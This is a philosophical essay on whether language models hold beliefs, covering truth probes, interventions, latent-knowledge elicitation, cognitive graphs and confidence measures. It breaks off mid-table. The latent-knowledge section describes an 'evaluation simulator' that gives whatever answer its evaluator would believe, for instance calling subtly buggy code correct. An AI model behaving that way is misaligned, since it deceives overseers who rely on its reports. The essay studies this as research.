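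| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together logically and survive rewording | It marks "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than seven" as false |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for different subjects | A reading that works for numbers has to be reversed for cities |
| Use | The model uses the state as a belief when it produces text | Researchers flip the state for "75 is bigger than 50", and the model still recommends the $50 record player over the $75 one to someone saving money |

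Accuracy does not require every belief to be true. The assistant's state about the settings file can be wrong one morning if states of the same kind are right on most mornings. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead. That would be closer to Lewis's principle of charity, which allows for errors that we would have made in the subject's place. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test, and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than merely reasonable ones. This choice restricts the tests to settled questions, so researchers can't use them on a model's beliefs about free will or the economy of 2050.

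Coherence includes what they call richness. If a method can read the state for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author", it should also work for the two sentences joined by "and". They admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject would have beliefs in some sense, but we would have trouble finding them.

The use criterion is the hardest to apply. True beliefs help both someone who wants to tell the truth and someone who wants to deceive, yet the two say opposite things. To judge whether a model uses a state as a belief, a researcher therefore needs some idea of what the model is trying to do.

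### How a linear probe works

Most searches for such states use probes. The simplest is a linear probe, which calculates

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The researcher gives the model a statement and records a list of activations, h, usually at the last token of the statement in a chosen layer. The probe receives only h. It multiplies each activation by the corresponding weight in the list w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which the researcher reads as the probability that the statement is true.

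Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but two are enough for an example. Let w = (2, 1) and b = −0.5. If a statement produces h = (1.2, −0.4), the total is

(2 × 1.2) + (1 × −0.4) − 0.5 = 1.5

and the sigmoid gives 0.82, so the probe labels the statement true. For a statement with h = (−0.6, 0.3) the total is −1.4, which gives 0.20, and the probe labels it false.

The researcher finds w and b by training the probe on statements known to be true or false. Let y be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. After each statement, a standard method adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to w. If the statement is true and p is 0.82, this moves w slightly towards h, so the next similar statement will score higher. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. If it does well, w points along what researchers call a truth direction, along which the activations for true statements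 lie further than those for false ones.

The 0.82 is not the model's credence. It indicates how closely these activations resemble those for statements that the researcher labelled true.

### The negation failure

In *The internal state of an LLM knows when it's lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and reported high accuracy on their own test sets. They selected the probes for accuracy alone, and their sets contained statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" but no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the layer and training method. This was no better than chance, even for probes trained on some other negated sentences.

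A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let t be 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let s be 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. Suppose the model's activations for the statement are h = (t, t×s).

| Statement | t | s | h | Score with w = (1, 1) | Score with w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Penguins can fly | −1 | 1 | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
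| Penguins cannot fly | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements ends up pointing along (1, 1). Its weights start at zero, and each true statement adds a positive multiple of (1, 1). A false statement has h = (−1, −1) and a negative y − p, so it also adds a positive multiple of (1, 1). The trained probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly, with a score of 2 or −2, but scores 0 on every negated one, which gives a probability of exactly 0.5. If it tilted slightly towards the second coordinate, it would get every negated statement wrong.

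The second coordinate, t×s, is the truth value the sentence would have with any "not" removed. For "Penguins cannot fly" it is −1, because "Penguins can fly" is false. The (1, 1) probe adds this value to the truth value of the sentence itself, and the two cancel out when the sentence contains a negation.

Bürger and colleagues found something like this in real models. According to Friedman and Duede, Bürger's team concluded that truth occupies two directions in a model's activations. One is a general direction, which carries over to new statements and topics and corresponds to t. The other depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated, like t×s. Friedman and Duede object that a truth direction that went largely unused would be very unlike anything in our own mental life. But a model may use the second direction, for example to evaluate "Penguins cannot fly" by first evaluating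 "Penguins can fly" and then reversing the result.

The simplified model is incomplete, though. In it, a probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements would learn (1, 0) and make no mistakes, but the real probes failed even after some training on negations. Real activations presumably vary with the topic or wording in ways the two coordinates leave out.

### Evidence that models use what probes find

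Marks and Tegmark (2023) changed a model's activations as well as reading them. They used mass-mean probes, which define the truth direction as the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. They then asked the model whether a statement was true or false, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token before and after shifting the activations along this direction. The shifts could make the model treat true statements as false and false statements as true. They also found that truth had a clearer linear structure in sufficiently large models, and that a direction learned from one set of statements affected the model's answers on others.

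This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the model's output depends on the state. But it covers only one task, labelling statements. A belief that umbrellas keep people dry should also affect what a model recommends to someone going out in the rain, and Herrmann and Levinstein suggest tests of that kind. They also see some evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's results, since the truth direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the one for negated statements. However, probes worked better in later layers as sentences became more complex, as we would expect if a model evaluates the parts of "A and B" before the whole. A method that allowed for this might turn out to be uniform.

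More recent work supports parts of this picture. Friedman and Duede cite a 2025 paper by Bao and colleagues, together with Marks and Tegmark's, as suggesting that probes can overcome many of the failures to generalise. They cite another, by Yuan and Søgaard and also from 2025, as showing that some of the Othello results generalise. But Friedman and Duede still find no consensus that language models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein describe methods that trace whole chains of computation inside a model. In 2025, researchers applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and found that it combined separately stored facts to answer a question, and chose rhyming words before writing the lines that led up to them. Much of the same machinery was active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. Combining stored facts is close to what beliefs do in reasoning, so these results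 are more direct evidence about use than a change in how a model labels a statement. But they concern one model that is now old, and they don't show that a single kind of state plays this role for every subject.

Goldstein and Levinstein also mention activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They report that oracles can uncover problems that fine-tuning introduced, even in cases quite unlike those the oracles were trained on. An oracle is more flexible than a probe because a researcher doesn't have to choose one property in advance. The researcher still has to intervene on the activations to find out whether the model uses the information in the oracle's answers.

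### What else a truth signal might track

A state can separate true from false statements without representing truth. Researchers have to use settled, unambiguous statements for training, and many other properties coincide with truth on such statements. Herrmann and Levinstein list several, including being easy to verify online, accepted by scientists, and believed by most Westerners. A signal in a chatbot might also track what the assistant would say.

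A probe's verdicts can be coherent even if it tracks what is true in a story, or what most people believe, rather than what is true. In 2022 Burns and colleagues developed a way to train a probe without labels for which statements are true. Roughly, their method looks for a direction on which each statement and its negation get opposite verdicts. A direction for truth would pass this test, but so would a direction for what is true in a story that settles every question, since either the statement or its negation would always be true in the story. What most people believe is less consistent, but often consistent enough to pass.

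To choose between two interpretations of an internal signal, researchers need cases where the interpretations predict different results. Many people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false, so a signal that marks this claim as true probably tracks popular belief. This test doesn't distinguish truth from what the assistant would say, because developers train assistants to correct well-known misconceptions. The truth and the assistant's answer differ only where the model has information that its answers don't reflect, and in those cases researchers usually don't know the right answer.

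The settings file is an easier case. A state that is active when the assistant opens src could represent the file's location or only the location given in the project's notes. When the command fails, the file's apparent location changes but the notes don't. If the state changes too, it probably represents the file's location. If it stays the same while the assistant searches elsewhere, it more likely represents the location given in the notes.

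Probe results also depend on the categories a researcher chooses. In Othello-GPT, probes for whether a square is black or white gave very different results from probes for whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. A probe can find only the distinctions it is trained to detect, and the model may use different ones.

### The impossibility of eliciting latent knowledge

Developers might be able to avoid decoding a model's internals by training it to report its own beliefs. In 2021, Paul Christiano and others named the problem of how to do this "eliciting latent knowledge", because the questions that matter are about things that are latent to the developers, who can't observe them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee success.

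They represent the agent's environment as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. A distribution is one set of circumstances in which the agent may have to answer, such as weather reports from a hotter country. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value that the agent's model of the world makes most probable, given what the agent observes.

- The agent and the developers share one set of variables. Each question names one variable, and each answer gives a single value for it.
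- The agent is never mistaken about what it observes.
- The developers can base rewards only on variables that they observe. An evaluator rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess.
- Training covers some of the possible distributions but not all. The evaluator makes no mistakes on those it covers, and makes mistakes on at least one of the others.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, meaning agents that behave optimally on every one of them. It is indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of these agents.

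Under these conditions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. An evaluation simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe.

The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. Suppose an agent judges whether code is correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. During training the engineer is always right, so both goals lead to the same answers and the same reward. Later the agent sees code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent with the first goal says "incorrect", and one with the second says "correct". Both agents were optimal throughout training, so a strategy that doesn't favor one over the other could have produced either.

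If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This companion result requires further technical assumptions, including that the agent's answers affect only its reward.

The theorem covers only indifferent feedback-based strategies, although the abstract describes it as covering every such strategy that depends only on behaviour. The result depends heavily on that condition. If training might produce any agent that performs perfectly, it follows fairly directly that training might produce one that later goes wrong. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't apply to a strategy that favours honest agents for some other reason, perhaps because honesty is easier to learn. It also doesn't apply if training covers every distribution on which the evaluator would make mistakes. Friedl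 and colleagues suggest using evidence about the model's internals as feedback, which could distinguish between two agents that behave alike.

But the same problem can arise with a probe. If researchers train it on statements they have labelled correctly, "true" and "what the researchers would call true" fit the labels equally well. The probe's accuracy on labelled statements can't show which of the two it detects, but interventions and cases where the two diverge can help. The theorem also assumes that the agent has a model of the world with definite probabilities, so we can't use it to determine whether language models have beliefs.

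### From concepts to a log of thoughts

Even a reliable truth direction would show only whether a model takes a given statement to be true. Chalmers sets a more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought-logging system would carry out his programme of computational interpretation continuously, listing a model's propositional attitudes as they change. For the coding assistant, part of the log might read:

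- Goal: the timeout is two minutes.
- Judgement, with credence 0.9: the settings file is in src.
- Goal: open the file in src.
- Action: open the file in src.

No log could list all the trivial beliefs that follow from each entry, so Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or letting people search for the ones that interest them. A fuller log would also record the model's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism that produced it.

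Existing methods are best at finding concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-encodes a model's activations so that only a few of its many units are active at once, in the hope that each unit stands for one thing. In 2024, Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, using up to 34 million units. In the largest version, just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded mainly to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Some units don't stand for concepts. One was active when the model was being sycophantic, and a model can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy.

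A proposition depends on how its concepts are combined as well as on which concepts it contains. "Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Japan" contains the same names and countries as "Greg lives in Japan and Maria lives in Italy." In 2024 Feng and colleagues used one set of probes to find names and countries in a model's activations and another to determine which were bound together, which let them recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." The method handles only a few kinds of simple statement, but it doesn't need a separate probe for every proposition.

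Showing that a model represents a proposition also doesn't show what attitude it takes to that proposition. The assistant might represent the proposition that the file is in src because it believes this, because the programmer has asked it to move the file there, or because it is working out what would happen if the file were there. Researchers have mostly used probes to look for belief-like states, where they can check the results against the facts. They have no similar list of correct answers for a model's goals.

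Causal tracing is a different method, used to find where a model stores a fact. Researchers corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer's activations bring the answer back. By adjusting the layer they found, they could make a model place the tower in Rome and advise people to fly there to see it. But when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", the altered model didn't name the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers takes this as a sign that the method had not found a robust representation of the proposition. The travel advice suggests that the adjusted state plays some of the role of a belief, but the failure to complete the reversed sentence shows that it doesn't play the whole role.

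### Whether internals can settle what behaviour leaves open

The assistant might inspect the parser because it thinks the bug is there, or merely because it cares more about parser bugs. Finding an internal state that tracked the evidence about the bug, but not how much each bug mattered, would help show which explanation was right, though internals might not settle every question about the case.

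But the assistant may have no such state. Both interpretations give the same products of credence and utility, and the assistant needs only these products to choose. If its internals contained only the products, inspecting them would not show which interpretation was correct, just as observing its behaviour did not. A representationalist would then have to say that the assistant has neither of the credences that the interpretations assign to it, while an interpretivist such as Dennett could say that its credence was always indeterminate.

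When a model has a suitable internal state, recognising it as a belief already involves interpretation. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the accuracy criterion resembles the principle of charity, because both assume that the subject is mostly right about obvious things. The coherence criterion plays the same role as an interpreter's assumption that the subject is rational. We also can't judge how the model uses the state without some view of its goals. Friedman and Duede argue that a probe can't distinguish a belief from something the system only takes for granted for a practical purpose, because the difference lies in how the state responds to evidence and to what is at stake. They conclude that researchers must watch how a system behaves in many different circumstances.

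Even so, representationalism remains distinct from interpretivism. Lewis's example of a defective calculator suggests why. The calculator stores a number because of what the same state does in other calculators of its kind. Similarly, we may need interpretation to work out which states serve as beliefs in models of a given design, but a particular model's internals then determine what it believes, even when its behaviour is misleading.

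If the assistant opens src but names another folder when asked where the file is, researchers could change the state that guides the command and ask again. If the answer changes too, the command and the answer depend on the same state, which the assistant uses differently when it speaks. If only the command changes, there are at least two states. Measuring activations can't then determine which of them is the assistant's belief, because that depends on whether the main role of a belief is to guide action or to guide speech as well.

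## Psychologically neutral descriptions of information states

If one state guides the coding assistant's commands and another guides its answers, a researcher can describe both without deciding which is the assistant's belief. The description would specify what information each state carries and what the state affects. It would be psychologically neutral, meaning it wouldn't imply that the assistant has the psychological states of humans or animals. DeVita wants such descriptions because he thinks words like "believe" mislead listeners. Chalmers wants them for a more practical reason, so that researchers can interpret AI systems before philosophers agree on whether the systems have minds.

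### Models, goals and probabilities

AI researchers have less loaded terms for much of what "belief", "desire" and "credence" describe. They say that a system has a model of its surroundings, a goal, and probabilities for various outcomes, and people don't usually think these require a mind. Chalmers counts such states as generalized propositional attitudes. He stipulates that a system can have one without consciousness or whatever else a critic thinks belief requires. A thermostat may have no beliefs, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. Similarly, the coding assistant might have a model on which the settings file is in src, and the goal that the timeout be two minutes.

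The categories of attitude may also need to change. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire are crude categories from everyday psychology, and Chalmers expects researchers to refine them for AI systems. More precise categories may eventually replace even "model" and "goal."

The contents of these attitudes need not resemble sentences either. A mouse's inner map of its surroundings has no subject or predicate, yet it can be right or wrong. Philosophers can specify its content as a spatial structure, or as the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) in which the map is accurate. If the coding assistant represented a project's folders in something like a tree diagram, one diagram could place the file in src and src beside the tests folder without a separate sentence for either fact.

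Chalmers admits that someone still has to define exactly when a system has a generalized attitude. He leaves the question of whether AI systems have genuine beliefs to a separate project. He expects that dispute to be partly verbal, because several notions are close to belief and a system may satisfy only some of them.

### Cognitive graphs

DeVita tries to say what a generalized propositional attitude might be. His proposal, cognitive graphing, appears in the same unpublished May 2026 manuscript as his criticism of interpretivism. The manuscript contains no experiments, and he leaves it to others to connect the graphs with findings about real models.

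A cognitive graph shows how a system gets from a query to an output by way of an information base, which comes from its training data. There are three main kinds of state:

- K-STATE: query → information base → a single true output
- B-STATE: query → information base → output, with a certainty value C from 0 to 1
- D-STATE: query → information base × ordering → the highest-ranked output

The letters K, B and D recall knowledge, belief and desire, but the definitions mention only information and what the system does with it. In a K-STATE, the system finds the information relevant to the query and produces a single true answer. A B-STATE has the same structure plus an estimate of how certain the answer is. In a D-STATE, the system ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal and returns the best one.

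A K-STATE depends on the world as well as on the system, because it requires a true output. If a country moves its capital, a model that still outputs the old one is no longer in a K-STATE about the capital, although nothing inside the model has changed. Whether truth and certainty are enough for knowledge is a further question.

The graphs still assign content to a system's states, because an information base must contain information about something. Like defenders of the library view, DeVita suggests that a model's output gets its meaning from the people who wrote the training text.

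DeVita explains the three states with the question "What color is the sky?" This query divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each possible answer. Strictly, each cell should be a set of worlds, because the sky could be blue in many worlds that differ in other ways, though he sometimes describes a cell as a single world. The system then compares the cells with what its information base contains about the sky and colour words.

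In a K-STATE, only the cell in which the sky is blue remains, and the system gives that answer. In a B-STATE, several cells remain, each with a probability, so the system might answer that it thinks the sky is a shade of blue. In a D-STATE, the system ranks the answers before choosing one. The ranking can come from the person asking or from the system itself.

DeVita's example of a D-STATE is a "desire" to answer correctly. For that goal, the best answer is the most probable one, so the ranking adds nothing to the probabilities in a B-STATE. For other goals, the ranking and the probabilities can differ. If someone wants a line about the sky to rhyme with "hay", the best output may be "grey" even if the system is certain that the sky is blue.

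### Problems and repairs

The objections and repairs below do not come from published sources unless one is cited. The problem about necessary truths, however, is a standard criticism of treating propositions as sets of worlds.

Block's lookup table fits the schema. The judge's line is the query, the stored conversations are the information base, and the next line is the output. DeVita could accept this, since he is describing the flow of information, not deciding what has a mind. But he also hoped to describe what is distinctive about the computational states of AI systems, and a schema that fits both a language model and a lookup table can't do that.

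The best repair is to require that a single item in the base be used to answer many queries. Suppose researchers change whatever makes a model answer that the sky is blue. If the model then recommends a different crayon for drawing the sky, the two answers probably depend on the same item. In the table, each answer has its own row, and changing one row leaves the others unchanged.

DeVita's definition still relies on interpretation, since to have one of these states a system must "be interpretable as handling queries and information" in roughly the way the graph shows. This has the same form as the interpretivist's definition of belief, with computational terms in place of mental ones, and it leads to the same problem of rival interpretations. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises that problem for Chalmers. If several incompatible sets of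 attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation, a log of a system's thoughts will depend partly on the interpreter's choices. Two different graphs can likewise fit the assistant's inspection of the parser, one showing a high certainty that the bug is there and the other showing equal certainties and an ordering that favours parser bugs.

A causal requirement would be better than "interpretable as". Each part of the graph would have to correspond to a part of the model, and changing that part of the model would have to change the output as the graph predicts. Researchers could test this by intervening on the activations, as they did with Othello-GPT. Some systems might still fit two graphs, but an intervention can rule out a graph even if it fits every output.

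DeVita likens the information base to the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer of a model reads and adds to. He compares looking something up in the base to the work of attention heads, which carry information from one token's list to another's. But the residual stream consists of activations, so it contains nothing about the sky until someone asks about it. The model's weights hold what it has retained from training. Chalmers locates standing attitudes there, and researchers have edited a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower there. The graph therefore needs a standing store in the weights, for facts such as the colour of the sky, and a working store in the context window and activations, for facts such as the location of the settings file.

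The possible-worlds reading identifies a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true. "Two plus two is four" and "There is no largest prime number" are both true in every possible world, so they would express the same proposition. A pocket calculator that displays 4 would then be in a K-STATE about every theorem of mathematics. The colour question avoids this problem because the sky could have been green. The best repair is to give mathematical propositions parts, so that the first is about two and four and the second is about primes. Sets of worlds could still specify the contents of maps and of other states that don't resemble sentences.

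The certainty value C also needs attention. DeVita suggests that a system in a B-STATE might report its confidence by averaging the probabilities of the possible answers. But if exactly one of n answers must be true, their probabilities add up to 1, so the average is always 1/n. With 0.7 for blue and 0.1 each for grey, white and black, it is

(0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.25

and it would also be 0.25 if the system had no idea which answer was right. His alternative, to report a probability for each answer, avoids the problem. If there has to be a single number, the natural choice is the probability of the answer that the system gives, here 0.7. A different number, the entropy, measures how undecided the system is among all the answers:

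H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The entropy is 0 bits when one answer has probability 1, about 1.36 bits in the example, and 2 bits when the four answers are equally likely.

DeVita's diagram also gives "blue" and its synonyms separate certainties, although synonyms express the same proposition. Semantic entropy, a method that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews, corrects for this. A researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, adds up the probability in each group, and calculates the entropy of the groups. If the model's 0.7 for blue consists of 0.4 for "Blue" and 0.3 for "It's blue", counting these as different answers gives an entropy of 2.05 bits, and grouping them brings it back to 1.36.

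### What the certainty value could measure

These calculations assume that the system has probabilities for its answers, but a researcher still has to find them. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) examines three common methods. Researchers ask a model how confident it is, ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, or read the probability it assigns to a token such as "Yes".

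Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about how confident they are, which makes sense only if a model has some degree of confidence to report. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 80 percent of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. Some of the researchers also warn that a model could achieve this just by imitating a well-calibrated person, which wouldn't matter if they wanted only useful numbers.

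Whether models have credences is less clear. Credences might explain how a model navigates a simulated space, but so might statistical patterns in text. A probe that separates true statements from false ones doesn't show that the model has degrees of confidence in them. Keeling and Street consider credences plausible but the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, the three methods may fail to measure them. This last doubt also affects DeVita's proposal, because a B-STATE requires a value for C, though not a credence.

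A model's stated confidence varies because the model samples it like any other text, so the figure may be 75 percent on one run and 90 percent on the next. This is a good reason not to trust a single report, but a researcher can collect many and see where they cluster. A person who is about 95 percent sure might also say 93 on one occasion and 97 on another.

The results of counting answers depend on the operator's settings. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives one of them 70 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. It will give that answer about 84 percent of the time at 0.5 and 60 percent at 2. Another setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens and can make all the answers the same. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, which is typical in training, with no tokens discarded. But they know of no mechanism that would make the resulting frequencies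 match the model's credences. Counting is also not a fully independent method. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) points out that with an identical prompt and enough repetitions, the frequencies converge on the model's own output probabilities.

To use token probabilities, a researcher needs a rule for getting from the probabilities of words to a credence in a proposition. Imagine that a model receives the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" It gives a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.20 to other affirmative words such as "sure", and 0.10 to "No" and its equivalents. It also gives 0.12 to "probably" and 0.08 to irrelevant words such as "triangle". Keeling and Street consider three rules, which give different results here:

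| Rule | Credence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | "Sure" affirms the claim just as well |
| Add up all the affirmative words | 0.70 | Irrelevant words lower the result |
| Divide the affirmative total by the affirmative and negative totals together | 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 | "Probably" also expresses an attitude to the claim, but the rule ignores it |

Counting "probably" as 0.75 and taking a weighted average would give the same credence to a model that always answers "probably" and to one that answers "Yes" three times out of four and "No" otherwise, though the two models might be in quite different states. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities, and no single wording is the correct one.

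### How far the measures agree

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the measures often give conflicting results and that each is sensitive to how researchers take it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models with seven to nine billion weights on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different preceding texts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

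The prompt also changed how the answers ranked. A correct answer had a 57 percent chance of scoring higher than a wrong one after the bare question, and a 76 percent chance after the original prompt. The figure for stated confidence was 70 percent, so which measure looked better depended on the prompt. On this test, the better measure clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

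Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt, probably because a model given only a question may be about to write a full sentence. A low probability for "Paris" as the first word would then reflect an expectation about wording, not doubt that Paris is the answer. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

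Stated confidence still reflects more than token probability. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google DeepMind. The token probabilities of the model's answers explained only about 10 percent of the variation in its stated confidence, while activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38 percent. When the researchers replaced those activations in a high-confidence case with ones from a low-confidence case, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were the same. The model therefore seems to evaluate an answer around the time it finishes writing it, and to use that evaluation later when asked for its confidence.

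That evaluation can be wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that a model's activations carry separate signals for calibration and stated confidence, along perpendicular directions. A change along one direction would leave the other signal unchanged.

A model's samples can also agree on a wrong answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement across samples with stated confidence on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence predicted correctness much better, and three further samples all agreed with some of the wrong answers. The study is too small to settle which measure is generally better. A person can also be certain of something false, so consistent errors don't show that agreement is a poor measure of C. How well a measure predicts correctness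 is a separate question from how well it captures the system's own state. A better test of the latter is whether the measure predicts what the system does.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with the option to abstain. Token probability and stated confidence, measured outside the abstention task, both helped predict when a model would abstain. Stated confidence improved the prediction beyond what token probability provided, even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma 3 27B, shifting the activations towards high confidence made the model abstain less often, and shifting them towards low confidence made it abstain more often.

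The researchers found the direction for this shift by comparing cases in which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases in which it barely did, so the direction may partly encode the inclination to abstain. The predictive results don't depend on that direction, and the activations contained more information about confidence than either measure captured. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal state with several dimensions. If they are right, neither measure is simply C, and a single number may not be enough. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that one number per case connected most of a strong model's answers, since a number inferred from behaviour can combine several internal signals.

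### The neutrality dilemma

Suppose that researchers agree on a measure of C, and find the coding assistant in a B-STATE with a certainty of 0.9 that the settings file is in src. This alone doesn't explain why the assistant opened src, since a system can contain information without using it. We must add that the assistant has a goal, and that it tends to do what would achieve the goal if the information were correct. To explain why it searched the disk next, we must also add that an error message lowers C. Each addition gives the B-STATE more of the role that beliefs play in people. Chalmers himself thinks that doing what one believes will bring about what one desires is plausibly part of believing and desiring.

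Neutral description therefore faces a dilemma, which neither Chalmers nor DeVita discusses directly. A neutral term that specifies enough of a state's role to explain action starts to resemble "belief", while one that specifies less explains little. The plain term K-STATE explains little, because knowing that Block's lookup table is in a K-STATE doesn't help predict its next line.

Chalmers can accept the resemblance. He wants terms that explain behavior as "belief" and "desire" do, but without implying a mind, and the resemblance shows that his terms explain behavior in that way. The resemblance is more awkward for DeVita, who wants a real alternative to interpretivism. If a B-STATE must act like a belief in order to explain anything, his remaining objection to "belief" is mainly that listeners will infer too much from it. A new word, like belief*, would stop helping once listeners treated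 it as a synonym for "belief".

One could avoid both sides of the dilemma by explaining a command only in terms of the algorithm's weights and activations. Chalmers grants that such explanations often predict better. But he argues that people would find them hard to follow, that they don't give the system's reasons for acting, and that they may miss generalizations, just as Dennett's Martians could miss them on Wall Street.

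In simple systems, a state can also explain action without coming close to being a belief. The thermostat's representation of the temperature, together with its goal, explains why the heating came on, and this explanation is adequate because the device has only one thing to do. The assistant uses the file's location to open the file, copy it and describe the project, and it revises the location when a command fails. A state that explains all of this must play much more of the role of a belief. A neutral description is therefore easy to maintain for thermostats but much harder for the systems whose beliefs people dispute.

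Neutral terms are most useful when a system's states don't divide up the way beliefs do. If one signal mainly determines whether a model answers and another mainly determines the confidence it states, researchers can give each signal its own value of C and describe what it affects. Calling one of them the model's credence would explain nothing further and could hide the fact that there are two signals.

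## Whether attitudes hold across contexts, and who holds them

Suppose the coding assistant goes straight to src to edit the settings file, but treats the file's location as unknown when asked to delete the file. Nothing on the disk has changed, so it would be odd to say that the assistant believed the file was in src and then stopped believing it. Every account discussed so far requires beliefs to be somewhat stable. An interpretation that fits only one command predicts nothing, a disposition is a tendency across many situations, and a state that guides a single output hardly plays the role of a belief. Each account also requires a bearer, something that has the belief, and with a language model there are several candidates.

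### Belief, acceptance and fragments

An engineer about to delete a folder may act as if there were no backup, even though she thinks there probably is one. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's terms, she accepts that there is no backup, meaning she treats the claim as good enough to act on, but she doesn't believe it. According to Friedman and Duede, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with the practical stakes. Over lunch, with nothing to delete, the same engineer will say there is a backup.

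Beliefs may vary across contexts. Many people can type a password that they can't recite. On a fragmentation view, such as the one Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo defend, such a person has the information for typing but lacks it for reciting, so no single list of beliefs describes her in both situations. An assistant that opens the src folder but names another folder when asked might be fragmented in the same way.

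Friedman and Duede argue that current probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. An accepted proposition affects what a system does, can concern any subject, and has to fit reasonably well with what else the system accepts, so it could satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria about as well as a belief does. But this is a problem only if researchers read a probe in a single setting. They could compare readings taken at high and low stakes. Friedman and Duede say that designing a suitable data set is a research task in itself, but they give no reason to think it impossible.

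They propose starting with behaviour. They treat the conversation as a language model's environment and suggest varying four parts of it: the model's weights and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available, and the contents of the context window. They want severe tests, meaning tests that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They accept that a result in one setting may not hold in another, and they consider slow progress appropriate.

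### A test for the coding assistant

Raising the stakes doesn't separate belief from acceptance by itself, because a believer also becomes more careful when a mistake would cost more. Suppose that acting on the file's supposed location is worth 1 if the location is right and −L if it is wrong, and that searching first always succeeds but costs c. An assistant with credence p should act at once if

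p − (1 − p)L ≥ 1 − c, which is the same as (1 − p)(1 + L) ≤ c

Suppose p is 0.9 and c is 0.2. If a mistake does no damage, L is 0 and the left side is 0.1, which is less than c, so the assistant should act at once. If L is 4, the left side is 0.5, which is more than c, so the assistant should search first, even though its credence is still 0.9.

Researchers can correct for this by raising the cost of searching until the assistant stops doing it. If it stops at a cost of c*, its implied credence is 1 − c*/(1 + L). An assistant with a steady credence of 0.9 will stop at 0.1 when L is 0 and at 0.5 when L is 4. If it instead stops at 1.5 when L is 4, its implied credence has fallen to 0.7, which suggests acceptance. But the assistant may also give the damage more weight than the researchers assumed, since a credence of 0.9 with an L of 14 would lead to the same choices. To check, they could ask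 the assistant to record the file's likely location in a log that nobody will act on.

| Change | Belief | Acceptance | Fragmented belief |
|---|---|---|---|
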